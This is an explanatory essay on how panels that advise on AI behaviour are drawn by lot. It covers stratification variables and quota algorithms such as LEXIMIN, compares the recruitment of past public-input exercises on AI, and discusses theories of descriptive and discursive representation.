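# Choosing stratification variables for panels that set AI values

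## How a panel is drawn and what a stratification variable does

AI developers, researchers and public bodies sometimes ask a small group of ordinary people how AI systems should behave, for example which requests a chatbot should refuse or what limits a government should put on automated decisions. The group speaks for a much larger public, so the organisers try to make it resemble that public. Forty people can match a country in only a few respects at once, so someone has to choose which characteristics to match. These characteristics, such as age or political party, are called stratification variables.

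Most of the practical knowledge comes from citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet over several days, hear experts, debate, and write recommendations on a policy question, often about climate. A few assemblies have covered AI. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, reports on one that brought together 40 citizens of French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. Nearly all the worked cases are about other subjects, but the draw works the same way whatever the subject, so the same methods apply directly to AI.

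### Two lotteries

Organisers usually hold two lotteries. In the first, they send invitations to randomly chosen households. Recipients who agree to take part fill in a short form about themselves and join the pool. In the second lottery, a computer program draws the panel, the people who will serve, from this pool. The draw is random within limits on how many people of each kind the panel may contain.

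*Why Sortition Algorithms?*, from the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that runs such lotteries ("sortition" is the old word for choosing representatives by lot), gives typical figures of 10,000 letters to a city of about 200,000 households, around 400 replies and about 50 seats. For a citizens' jury in England, the foundation wrote to 7,000 addresses to recruit 34 people, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Who took part in the Citizens' Jury?*. *3. Representative*, guidance from Involve, a British charity for public participation, describes other ways to fill a pool, including recruiters who approach people by telephone or in the street and polling companies' standing lists of volunteers. It treats the double lottery as the gold standard, partly because every adult in the area has the same chance of an invitation.

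The second draw has limits because few people accept the invitation, and those who do differ from those who don't. The University of Zurich's *Composition* reports that most of the 2,004 people who registered for the 2025 Swiss Citizens' Assembly were men, and that the second draw corrected this imbalance. A plain lottery among the volunteers would have reproduced it. *Mini-Public Selection* (Flanigan, Gölz and Procaccia, 2023) gives an example in which 18% of the public but only 5% of the pool is "not very concerned" about climate change. A plain draw of 100 people from that pool would seat about five such people, while a proportional panel needs about 18.

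Chance can unbalance a panel even when the pool isn't skewed. If a pool were exactly half women, a plain random draw of 40 people would include 19 to 21 women only a little more than a third of the time.

### Strata, quotas and cells

The textbook remedy is stratified sampling, in which the organisers divide the pool into non-overlapping groups (strata) and give each a fixed number of seats. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) uses a panel of 25 with six seats for people aged 18–29, eight for ages 30–44, seven for ages 45–64 and four for anyone older. A simple lottery within each group fills its seats.

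This is easy to explain and works well for a single variable. With two variables, the strata have to be combinations, or cells, such as young women or old men, each with its own exact number of seats. The number of cells grows quickly as variables are added. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026), which deals with assemblies that renew their membership over time, points out that six variables with three values each already give over 700 cells. A panel has far fewer seats than that.

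So organisers mostly set marginal quotas instead. A marginal quota is a lower and an upper limit on one value of one variable, taken alone. If $n$ is the number of panel members who have that value, the panel must satisfy

$$\ell \leq n \leq u,$$

and it must do so for every value of every variable on the list.

Quotas are more general than strata, as *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) explains. Any set of strata can be written as quotas by treating each stratum as a value and setting its lower and upper limits equal. Not every set of quotas can be written as strata, because quotas can allow a range between the limits and, more fundamentally, can apply to overlapping groups, such as women and young people. The team had data from ten real assemblies in Europe and North America, and strata could not have expressed the organisers' quotas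 in any of them.

The drawback of this flexibility is that separate quotas on gender and age do not directly limit the ages of the women. A panel can meet both quotas even if every young person on it is a man.

### A 40-seat example

Each quota is the population share times 40, rounded to a whole seat, with a tolerance of one seat either way. The shares below are invented.

| Variable | Value | Share of public | Share × 40 | Quota |
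|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Women | 51% | 20.4 | 19–21 |
| | Men | 49% | 19.6 | 19–21 |
| Age | Under 35 | 28% | 11.2 | 10–12 |
| | 35–54 | 33% | 13.2 | 12–14 |
| | 55 and over | 39% | 15.6 | 15–17 |
| View of AI | More concerned than excited | 45% | 18.0 | 17–19 |
| | Equally concerned and excited | 38% | 15.2 | 14–16 |
| | More excited than concerned | 17% | 6.8 | 6–8 |

A tolerance of one seat matters little for women but more for people who are excited about AI, whose share of the panel can range from 15% to 20%. For very small groups, it can remove the guarantee of a seat. A group with 2% of the population is due 0.8 of a seat, which rounds to one. A tolerance of one seat then gives a quota of 0–2, which a panel with nobody from that group would meet. Involve advises organisers of smaller assemblies to recruit extra members from such groups, so that no one has to represent a whole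 group alone.

The organisers decide how much slack to leave in the quotas. The sample file in the Sortition Foundation's *Core Concepts*, the manual for its selection software, allows 45 to 55 women on a panel of 100. Narrow limits make the panel match the public more closely, but they also make volunteers' chances of selection more unequal, and sometimes the pool cannot meet them. Sortition Europe (2024) drew 40 people from a pool of 99. It aimed for balance on gender, age, education and views on the EU, but could not hit every target.

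The table has eight quotas on three variables, but real lists are longer. The ten assemblies in the 2021 study used between four and eight variables, and de Azevedo and Gölz say a typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas.

### What LEXIMIN does

Usually a vast number of panels would satisfy the quotas, and the program has to pick one. Older programs filled the seats one at a time and stopped when they had a valid panel. This unintentionally left some volunteers with almost no chance of selection.

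LEXIMIN, the procedure that Flanigan and colleagues designed, controls those chances directly. It assigns probabilities only to panels that meet every quota, and sets them so that the lowest selection chance in the pool is as high as possible. Without reducing that chance, it then makes the second-lowest as high as possible, then the third-lowest, and so on. Finally, it draws one panel at random according to these probabilities.

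Their smallest example has five volunteers and three seats. Alice and Ciara are young women, Dan is a young man, Bob is an old man and Ella is an old woman. The quotas require exactly two young people and one old person, and at least one member of each gender. Exactly one of Bob and Ella must serve, so their chances add up to 1 and the lower of the two can be at most one half. LEXIMIN gives them one half each. The three young people share two seats and get two thirds each. LEGACY, the Sortition Foundation's previous program, would have given Ella one third and Bob two thirds.

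In the same example, if we drop the age quota and keep the gender quota, all five volunteers can have an equal chance of three in five, but some draws will seat two old people and others none. Adding a stratification variable guarantees something about the panel's make-up, but it does so by shifting chances of selection from people whose group is plentiful in the pool to people whose group is scarce.

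With real pools, the two programs differ greatly in the lowest chance of selection they give any volunteer. In the assembly with the largest pool in the data, 1,727 people volunteered for 110 seats, so the average chance was 6.4%. LEGACY gave at least one volunteer a chance of at most 0.03%, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%.

There are alternatives to LEXIMIN. The Sortition Foundation's software now defaults to Maximin, a simpler relative that only maximises the lowest chance of selection. De Azevedo and Gölz propose giving every valid panel the same probability, which amounts to drawing 40 names at random, checking the quotas, and redrawing until a panel meets them. Doing this literally would take far too long, so their program uses a shortcut, and it produced a panel in 78 of 86 real cases. These methods distribute the chances of selection differently, but they all start from a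 finished list of quotas.

### Five families of variables

Anything that volunteers can report on a form could go on that list. For panels on AI the candidates fall into five families.

| Family | A question for the form | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | What is your highest qualification? | Census |
| Politics | Which party did you vote for at the last general election? | Election results |
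| Stated values | Which matters more to you, personal freedom or protecting people from harm? | Survey of values |
| Prior attitudes to AI | Does the spread of AI make you more concerned or more excited? | Opinion survey |
| Relationship to AI | How often did you use an AI chatbot for work last month? | Survey of use |

Panels are balanced on demographics by default. A German assembly on democracy balanced only on gender, age, education, federal state, size of municipality and migrant background, according to Bürgerrat Demokratie's *How sortition works*. Involve lists demographic balance as essential and balance on attitudes as desirable "where relevant".

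The other families have precedents too, mostly outside AI. Involve mentions assemblies that matched the public on "value modes", a scheme that sorts people by their underlying values, and a 2017 assembly on Brexit whose members had voted 52% leave and 48% remain. That vote belongs to two families because it is both a political fact about each member and a prior attitude to the subject. *Citizen-informed scenarios to shape energy demand reduction strategies* (2026) reports on an energy panel that the Sortition Foundation balanced on concern about climate change and political views as well as demographics. It notes that assemblies have seldom balanced on political views, and that this has led to political imbalance.

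Relationship to AI is the family of variables with the least settled practice. A near parallel is a British panel on distributed acoustic sensing, a technique that uses fibre-optic cables to detect vibrations. In *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026), the most important criterion was how far a person lived from the cable, and the organisers also set quotas on what people already knew. For AI, plausible substitutes for distance include use at work, exposure to automated decisions and technical knowledge, but they would pick out different people. Requiring technical knowledge for entry can also distort a panel. In the 2023 policy brief, Flanigan and colleagues imagine a panel on AI regulation that admits only applicants with technological expertise, and expect it to tilt towards the young and the educated.

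The last column of the table matters in practice because a quota needs a target. Involve says organisers must know an attitude's distribution in the population beforehand, from an election or a robust survey. A census gives the number of people over 55, but estimates of how many people are "concerned" about AI vary with the survey, its wording and the month it ran.

### Groups that deliberate and groups that only rate

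The Swiss project on AI consulted the public through an assembly, in which 40 people deliberated, and a survey of 734 residents. Many exercises on AI values are more like the survey. Each participant works alone at a screen, scoring a chatbot's answers or voting on statements, and the organisers add up the results. Assemblies and surveys can use the same five families of stratification variables, but the choice among them has different consequences for each.

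Panels differ from surveys partly in size. A group that makes up 5% of the public would supply about 37 people in a survey sample of 734 and two on a panel of 40. If only 22 of the 37 take part, analysts can restore the group's share by giving each of their answers more weight. They can do this for any variable they have recorded if they know its distribution in the population, so they can leave part of the decision about which variables to use until after the data are in. Organisers can't reweight a panel's discussion. If no one on the panel has had a loan application turned down by an algorithm, the members deliberate without that experience, so organisers need to consider it before the draw.

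A rating sample is worth balancing on a variable only if that variable predicts the ratings, because otherwise correcting the imbalance doesn't change the average. A deliberating panel can also need balancing on a variable that doesn't predict votes, because this can bring in people who know things the other members need to hear.

Deliberating panels and rating samples differ most in the effect of a quota on prior attitudes. On a deliberating panel, the quota fixes only the attitudes people start with. Flanigan and colleagues define their climate quota by members' attitudes before deliberation, and they expect members' opinions to diverge from the general public's afterwards because members have had time to learn and listen. People in a rating sample have little time to change their minds. If the question on the form is close to the one they then rate, the quota largely determines the result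 in advance, and the exercise repeats the survey that supplied the target.

### The list comes first

Research on the draw has advanced considerably in a few years, but almost all of it starts after someone has chosen the variables. Flanigan and colleagues take the pool and the quotas as given. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025), on how to replace members who drop out, describes the quotas as "practitioner-chosen". De Azevedo and Gölz see it as a merit of their method that the quotas alone determine the probabilities, which leaves organisers no discretion in the draw itself, although they still have discretion over the list of variables.

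Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies* that existing methods "take the chosen attributes and categories as given", and that how to choose them is "very unclear". If the three rows on views of AI were deleted from the 40-seat example, LEXIMIN would still return a panel that meets every remaining quota, with chances of selection as fair as the rules allow. Thirty of the 40 members might be AI enthusiasts, and no check in the procedure would flag it.

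## What public-input exercises on AI have balanced on so far

Organisers of public-input exercises on AI have balanced their samples almost entirely on demographics. Several also asked participants how much they use AI or what they think of it, but none of the accounts below mentions a quota on AI use, attitudes to AI, political party or stated values. Most of these exercises recruited hundreds of people online, so they are closer to surveys than to a 40-seat assembly, even when the participants deliberated.

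### Two American exercises on Polis

In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the research organisation Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. Participants used the website Polis to submit short statements and vote on one another's. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a language model on it.

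Collective Constitutional AI recruited 1,002 US adults through the survey company PureSpectrum and balanced them on age, gender, income and geography. It left out race because it relied on PureSpectrum's demographic tracking tools, which did not cover it.

Participants had to be familiar with AI. On one list, respondents ticked topics they had discussed with friends or family in the past month, and on another, subjects they had read news articles about in the past four months. Only people who ticked generative AI on both lists could take part. The team added this filter because pilots without it had produced more spam, and attempts to teach participants about the subject had not solved the problem.

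Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required people to have recently both read about generative AI and discussed it, which is a much stricter condition, so we can't tell from the 58% how many adults it excluded. The filter also changes what the demographic balance means. For example, the sample may have had the right number of older people, but all of them had talked about AI in the past month. When CIP announced the results, it described the participants as "a representative group of 1,000 Americans" and did not mention the filter.

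There was no quota on opinions, but the way the team counted votes did part of the same job. Polis's method sorts participants into groups according to how they vote, and in this case it found two. The team scored each statement by multiplying together the estimated probability of agreement in each group. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, its score is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72,$$

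which just misses the cut-off of 0.723 that the team ended up with. The smaller group counts as much as the larger one, so a majority can't simply outvote it. Of course, this only protects opinions that got into the sample in the first place.

In another Polis exercise, *Understanding Americans’ Views on AI*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill used a longer list of variables. They recruited over 1,000 Americans by quota and report that the sample was representative on gender, race and ethnicity, region, urban or rural residence, income and, apart from a shortage of 18–24-year-olds, age. So a different recruiter was able to balance on race. The sample still had slightly too many Democrats. The paper does not list party among the matched variables, so this looks like a small case of demographic quotas not producing political balance.

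### Samples from many countries

International exercises face the extra problem that it's unclear what the sample should match. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in online studies. Participants filled in a survey, then talked to a range of language models and rated the replies.

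Kirk and colleagues matched their UK and US samples to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Such samples were available only for those two countries and required at least 300 people each. They still came out somewhat skewed, which the researchers partly corrected afterwards. Everywhere else, they ran separate national studies, 33 in all, with quotas meant to recruit a similar number of people from each world region, and balanced gender where they could. These quotas make regions easier to compare but don't reflect each region's share of the world's population. All participants had to speak English, and the researchers acknowledge that the dataset still skews white, Western and educated.

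They also collected a lot of information that they did not use to balance the sample. Participants described their values in their own words, wrote instructions for an ideal AI model, and rated how important it was for a model to have various qualities. They also reported how familiar they were with language models: 28% were very familiar, 61% somewhat familiar and 10% not familiar at all. Everyone got a short introduction to the technology, and the 10% who were not familiar with it stayed in the study, though many of them would have failed the entry test for Collective Constitutional AI.

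The importance ratings offer some evidence about which questions could be useful stratification variables. On a scale from 0 to 100, factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89. A quota on those answers would do little, because nearly everyone agrees. Value alignment averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so there was disagreement to balance.

A case report normally describes only what the organisers did, so we can't tell from it how balancing on different variables would have changed the results. PRISM is a partial exception because it links every rating to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. Analysts can draw differently balanced subsamples from the data and compare the results, at least for the kinds of people who took part.

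OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries for a study it published in August 2025. Participants ranked four possible replies to each contentious prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a wide spread of age, gender, race, education and AI use, but doesn't mention quotas or target distributions for any of these. About a third of the participants lived in the US, which has roughly 4% of the world's population, so the sample was not proportional by country. OpenAI says that the English requirement and other entry criteria introduced selection bias.

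The mix of participants matters because OpenAI adopted some changes where they disagreed with a model's reading of the Spec. Participants agreed with that reading about 80% of the time on average. A group with more people from India or Kenya, for example, might have disagreed on different points.

OpenAI's researchers later reused the same participants' work in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). They published the criteria that participants had written and rated for good and bad replies, along with a condensed version containing only the most highly rated ones. They warn that the condensed version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants. In a follow-up test, 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries ranked fresh replies. Both groups preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, where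 guessing would give 50%. This is mild evidence that the criteria weren't peculiar to the first group. The test reveals little about quotas, since it compared old participants with new ones rather than comparing different lists of variables.

### The Community Forums

Meta has run Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. The forums use Deliberative Polling, in which participants answer a survey, discuss proposals in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again.

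In October 2023, people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US discussed how chatbots should behave. According to *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024), the polling company YouGov interviewed 16,344 people from its standing lists of volunteers, and 5,476 of them, about a third, were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of these and kept the other 1,502 as a control group, who would answer the surveys without deliberating. 1,545 people deliberated, nearly twice as many as planned. Apparently the organisers did not hold a second draw to fill a fixed number of seats.

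YouGov corrected the make-up of the sample afterwards by weighting participants on the combination of age and gender, on education and, in the US, on race. In the first breakdown of participants, 26 of the 336 Brazilians (7.7%) had primary education or less. In a later comparison with the control group the figure is 21.7%, presumably after weighting. If so, weighting made those 26 people's answers count almost three times as much in the results, but the other participants could still hear from only 26 people in that group.

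The Stanford team checked "attitudinal representativeness" by comparing how participants and the control group rated the proposals before the deliberation, but there were no quotas on attitudes. With 36 proposals, chance alone should produce about two statistically significant differences per country. The team found three in Brazil, two in Spain and one in the US, but 13 in Germany. For example, German participants were more opposed than the control group to letting chatbots use people's online activity to personalise conversations (4.0 against 5.0 on a scale from 0 to 10).

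Chang and colleagues point out that the German differences were small, at most 1.1 points, and that both groups leaned the same way on each proposal. But the groups' attitudes differed even though their age and gender distributions were similar. This may be because participants had to give up a weekend, while the control group only had to fill in a second survey.

The check also can't show whether people who were interested in taking part differ from those who weren't, because everyone in the control group had said they were interested. Participants and controls would share any such difference. A harder test would have compared participants with the two thirds of people YouGov had already interviewed who weren't interested.

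The participants probably used AI more than the public did. Before the event, 59.5% of the American participants had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot. Five months earlier, in the headline of the survey that Huang and colleagues cite, the Pew Research Center had reported that few Americans had tried ChatGPT. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because use was growing and the questions differed, but we'd expect people who volunteer for a weekend of discussion about chatbots to use them more than the public does.

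The next forum, in October 2024, involved about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. According to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a summary from the Stanford centre that houses the lab, the sample was representative on gender and varied in age, education and urban or rural residence. Participants and the control group were balanced on demographics and on attitudes to AI. This is the closest any of these exercises came to balancing on prior attitudes, but both groups were recruits who could have been more enthusiastic about AI than the populations of their countries. CDDRL does not say whether the organisers arranged the balance or only observed it.

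It is also unclear whom the participants represented. CDDRL calls them representative of each country's general population. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* describes the same people as a representative sample, but also says the company was seeking feedback from its users. A sample that matches the census would probably not match Meta's user base, which excludes everyone who avoids its products.

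In November 2025, Meta held a forum on AI wearables such as smart glasses, with 550 people from India and the US. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) describes the 261 Indian participants as representative of India's general population, but 61.8% were men, about 45% were graduates and only 17.6% lived in rural areas, where most Indians live. They were also fairly heavy users of AI, and 36.8% used it for one to three hours a day for work or school. So a sample that organisers call representative may not be balanced even on demographics.

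Dropout can also unbalance a sample if the people who leave differ from those who stay. Serban's *Deliberating AI in India* describes a national deliberation that began with a survey of 1,068 people. Of these, 570 went into the participant and control groups, and 271 completed the survey after deliberating.

### Newer exercises and public panels

Several recent exercises are hard to compare because the organisers' public summaries don't list any recruitment variables. In November 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash took part in a joint forum on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* reports a "representative sample" of 503 people in the US and India. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* names some of the outside organisations that checked the briefing materials for balance, but it calls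 the samples nationally representative without saying on which characteristics.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also ran an exercise on legislation in October 2025. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the US and another 52 from Colorado discussed the proposals in a Colorado law on automated decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The law was written to protect Colorado residents, so giving them a separate sample comes close to selecting people by their relationship to AI. The measure is crude, though, because it doesn't distinguish someone whom an algorithm has turned down for a flat from a neighbour who has never faced an automated decision.

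American governments and civic groups have begun to run their own panels. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) names the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI, the Utah Common Ground Panels on AI and Engaged California. It doesn't describe how any of them chose participants, so the comparison below omits them.

### The exercises compared

The table shows how each exercise with enough published detail handled the five families of variables. "Balanced" means the organisers recruited people to match a target, and "weighted" means they adjusted the results afterwards. "Recorded" means they only collected or reported the information. A dash means no reported use.

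| Exercise | Demographics | Politics | Stated values | Prior attitudes to AI | Relationship to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Balanced: age, gender, income, geography | – | – | – | Entry filter: had read about and discussed generative AI |
| Polis exercise on Americans' views of AI | Balanced: gender, race, region, urban or rural residence, age, income | Recorded | – | – | – |
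| PRISM, 2023 | Balanced: age, ethnicity and gender in the UK and US; region, and gender where possible, elsewhere | – | Recorded | Recorded | Recorded |
| Community Forum, 2023 | Weighted: age, gender, education; also race in the US | – | – | Recorded; compared with control group | Recorded |
| Community Forum, 2024 | Representative on gender; others recorded | – | – | Balanced between participants and control group only | Recorded |
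| OpenAI, 2025 | Recorded: age, gender, race, education | – | – | – | Recorded |
| Wearables forum, 2025 (India) | Recorded: gender, age, education, urban or rural residence | – | – | Recorded | Recorded |

Demographics are the only kind of variable that any of these organisers reports using to match a sample to the public, and they don't all use the same ones. Every row includes gender and age in some form, but only two include income, and one of the two American samples that used quotas leaves out race.

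Public-input exercises on AI have almost never balanced on politics or stated values, or even recorded them. Organisers of panels on other subjects have used quotas for both, so such quotas are feasible. The most likely explanation is convenience. Survey companies already hold their volunteers' age and gender, but for a quota on values, organisers would have to choose a questionnaire, give it to every volunteer before deciding whom to accept, and find a population figure to match.

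Convenience explains less about the two families of exercises that concern AI itself. The organisers of the forums already asked people what they thought of AI and how much they used it. YouGov's 2023 interviews could have supplied rough targets, since they reached about 4,000 people in each country, including those who didn't want to take part. In Collective Constitutional AI, a filter turned away people who had never discussed generative AI, whereas a quota would have reserved places for them.

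## Philosophical arguments about what a panel should reproduce

Some political theorists think that people who have lived similar lives represent each other best. If they are right, there is a reason of principle, and not only convenience, to balance a panel on demographics such as age and gender. Others would fill the seats according to what people believe or how they think. These views lead to different stratification variables, and sometimes to different numbers of seats for the same group.

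| Goal | The panel should include | Variables it favours | Seats for a small group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive representation | People who share the public's experiences | Demographics, relationship to AI | Usually proportional |
| Discursive representation | Someone for each main position on the subject | Sorting of statements, prior attitudes, stated values | Enough to put its case |
| Cognitive diversity | People who approach problems in different ways | Ways of reasoning, perhaps with demographics as a proxy | At least one |
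| Mirroring of opinion | Each view in the same proportion as in the public | Prior attitudes, politics | Proportional |

The theorists below wrote about parliaments, or about panels on other subjects. The AI examples are illustrations of their arguments, not findings.

### Shared experience

In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, the political scientist Mansbridge (1999) defines descriptive representatives as people whose own lives are in some sense typical of the people they represent. The idea covers experience as well as visible traits, so a legislator who used to farm is a descriptive representative of farmers. On an AI panel, a courier who gets his shifts from an algorithm would descriptively represent other couriers who do. Descriptive representation therefore includes people's relationship to AI as well as their demographics.

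A common objection to giving groups seats is that the list of groups would never end. Two critics whom Mansbridge quotes asked in 1981 whether left-handers and redheads should have seats too. She answers that a representative body has to deliberate, which means working out which policies are good and where people's interests conflict, and also to aggregate, which means settling those conflicts by counting votes. Left-handers need a voice in deliberation when their experience is relevant to the decision, for example about the design of surgical instruments. They need votes in proportion to their numbers when their interests conflict with other people's. On this view, no single list of variables is correct for all panels, because the relevant groups change with the subject.

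Right-handed politicians can often represent left-handers well enough, because they can learn what left-handers need and may lose the next election if they ignore it. Mansbridge thinks shared experience is hardest to replace when a group distrusts the people who would otherwise speak for it, or when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that people haven't yet worked out or put into words what they want. Nobody can brief an outsider on such interests beforehand, but someone with the experience can respond when the discussion takes an unexpected turn. *Contingent Yes Revisited* gives the example of the Black Maternal Health Caucus in the US Congress, where Black women legislators developed new ideas by talking to one another.

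Uncrystallized interests are probably common in debates about AI. Few people have a settled view on whether a chatbot should keep reminding a lonely user that it isn't a person. Panel members also don't stand for re-election, so they lack the incentive a right-handed politician has to look after left-handed voters. This makes the case for descriptive representation stronger for panels than for parliaments.

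But people don't always act for the group they resemble. Mansbridge cites Irene Diamond's research on New Hampshire, which had the highest percentage of women legislators of any US state. Most of them didn't see themselves as acting for women. The job paid $200 a year and few people competed for it, so it attracted many older homemakers with little political ambition. A gender quota wouldn't prevent this on a panel, because it sets how many women serve but doesn't control which women volunteer.

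Mansbridge suggests that a group is a good candidate for reserved places if its share of seats is lower than chance would produce, its members think they can represent themselves, and dominant groups have ever deliberately made that difficult or illegal. By this test, racial groups in the US are stronger candidates than regional ones, so Collective Constitutional AI's decision to balance on geography but not race is hard to defend on principle.

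### Interests, opinions and perspectives

The philosopher Iris Marion Young explains why a quota on women needn't assume that women agree. In a chapter of her book *Inclusion and Democracy*, which appeared in Portuguese as Young (2006), *Representação política, identidade e minorias*, she distinguishes three things about a person that someone else can represent:

- An **interest** is whatever a person needs to reach their own ends, such as money or political influence.
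- An **opinion** is a principle, value or priority that guides their judgement about what should happen.
- A **social perspective** is what they notice and understand because of their position in society.

Suppose two translators have lost work to AI. Both have an interest in finding new income. Their opinions differ, since one wants a tax on AI companies and the other thinks the government shouldn't intervene. But both have watched their clients switch to machine translation and know what happened to their rates, which an economist on the panel might not know to ask about.

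A demographic quota can be used to recruit people with this kind of knowledge, so a gender quota could be worthwhile on a deliberating panel even if women and men had identical opinions about AI. A panel with the right number of people who are worried about AI could still miss some of this knowledge, because all of those people could be office workers.

*Social Difference as a Political Resource*, another chapter of the same book, argues that a discussion goes wrong when one partial perspective dominates how the problem is defined. People in other social positions can correct this bias and help the group predict what a policy would do. This claim is partly empirical, and it would be false for a particular panel if the extra members stayed silent or had the same information as everyone else.

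### Do demographic quotas stereotype people?

The claim that only women can represent women seems to imply that all women share something essential that men lack. Mansbridge calls this assumption essentialism and considers it the greatest drawback of choosing groups for special representation. It hides differences within the group and implies that a woman can't represent men. If a panel has two members from an ethnic minority, the other members may treat those two as spokespeople for the minority.

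Young answers that members of a group share a position in society, which shapes what they see without determining who they are. Mansbridge justifies quotas by the barriers a group has historically faced rather than by its nature, so the need for quotas can end once those barriers are gone. She also wants enough representatives to show the disagreements within the group. She thinks Congress represented African Americans better with both William Gray and George Crockett than it would have with only one of them. Gray declined to back the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, while Crockett attacked the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa.

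Refusing to use quotas also has a drawback. *Reevaluating the Contingent Yes* describes a dilemma in women's representation between essentialising women and reinforcing male dominance. Mansbridge's later *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (2015) adds that descriptive representation can draw attention to people's backgrounds and away from their ability and willingness to promote good policies.

I think the charge is weaker against a panel with many marginal quotas than against reserved seats in a parliament.

  

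Every member counts towards a quota on every variable, so nobody is on the panel only as a woman or only as a young person. Organisers also needn't tell members which quotas they helped to fill. The objection that quotas reduce members to a single trait is stronger for very small groups, where one or two people have to stand for the whole group. Quotas on opinion carry a similar risk, because a member who knows she was chosen as an AI enthusiast may feel she has to remain one.

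### Choosing people for their positions

The political theorist Anne Phillips contrasted a "politics of presence", which is about who takes part, with a "politics of ideas". *Discursive Representation* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2008) applies the contrast to citizens' juries. Organisers who select members by age, income and ethnicity practise the politics of presence, which does not guarantee that socially different people will bring different ideas.

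Dryzek and Niemeyer propose representing discourses instead. A discourse is a shared way of making sense of a subject, including assumptions about what exists, who can act, what motivates them, how they relate to one another, and which metaphors fit. One discourse about AI might treat chatbots as tools that competent adults use, and another as products that companies push on vulnerable people.

They give three main arguments. First, a policy benefits from criticism from every side, and a good criticism is just as useful when few people hold the view behind it. Second, a group that starts out leaning one way tends to move further that way as it talks, so it needs strong opposing voices from the start. Third, most people draw on several discourses at once. A government employee may prefer one party's morals but vote for another to protect her job. Her vote expresses only one of these concerns,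 but a panel that includes both discourses can consider both.

To find the discourses, Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest Q methodology, which compares how people rank the same set of statements. It works as follows:

1. Researchers collect several hundred statements about the subject from discussion groups, letters to newspapers, speeches and similar sources.
2. They choose 35 to 60 that cover the different elements of a discourse.
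3. Participants, perhaps several hundred randomly selected people, sort the statements from "most agree" to "most disagree".
4. Factor analysis, a statistical technique for summarising correlations, finds a small number of typical sorting patterns. Researchers interpret each pattern as a discourse.
5. Each person gets a loading on each discourse, which is the correlation between their own sort and the typical one. People with high loadings are candidates for the panel.

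Here is an invented miniature with five statements, which each person must rank from +2 to −2.

| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot is a tool and nothing more | +2 | +1 | −1 |
| Adults can judge for themselves what a chatbot tells them | +1 | +2 | −2 |
| AI companies and their users want the same things | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Giving a child a chatbot is like leaving her with a stranger | −1 | −2 | +1 |
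| AI companies will put profit before safety | −2 | −1 | +2 |

The correlation between two sorts is the sum of the products of their scores divided by 10, the sum of squares of each sort. For Ann and Ben this gives

$$\frac{(2)(1)+(1)(2)+(0)(0)+(-1)(-2)+(-2)(-1)}{10}=0.8.$$

Cara's correlation with each of them is −0.9. Ann and Ben could therefore represent one discourse and Cara another, whatever their ages or jobs.

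Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of a study of Russia in the late 1990s that found three political discourses, one of which favoured economic development under a disciplined autocracy. The two people who fitted that discourse best were a student who called herself a nonpartisan atheist and a construction worker who claimed not to care about politics. Someone setting demographic quotas would have had little reason to group them together.

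A practical advantage of discursive representation for AI panels is that organisers who only want each discourse represented don't need a reliable estimate of its share of the public. But they have to get people to sort dozens of statements before the draw, which takes much longer than asking their age.

The method also gives researchers a lot of power, because they choose the statements and interpret the patterns. Nobody has elected the resulting representatives. Dryzek and Niemeyer suggest using statements from ordinary political language, asking participants whether the descriptions fit them, and involving citizens in the analysis. These steps would help, but researchers would still decide how many discourses to recognise.

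Choosing the people with the highest loadings could also fill the panel with unusually single-minded members. Dryzek and Niemeyer think such members might suit a panel that generates ideas, while people who draw on several discourses might be better at reaching a verdict. They admit this is speculative. Critics of opinion quotas also worry that the quotas settle the outcome in advance, but members can change their positions. *Changing Orientations Toward Australian Democracy* (Niemeyer, Batalha and Dryzek, 2013) used Q methodology at the Australian Citizens' Parliament and found that participants' orientations changed significantly, most notably towards greater contentment with the country's democracy.

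### Diversity as a way to find better answers

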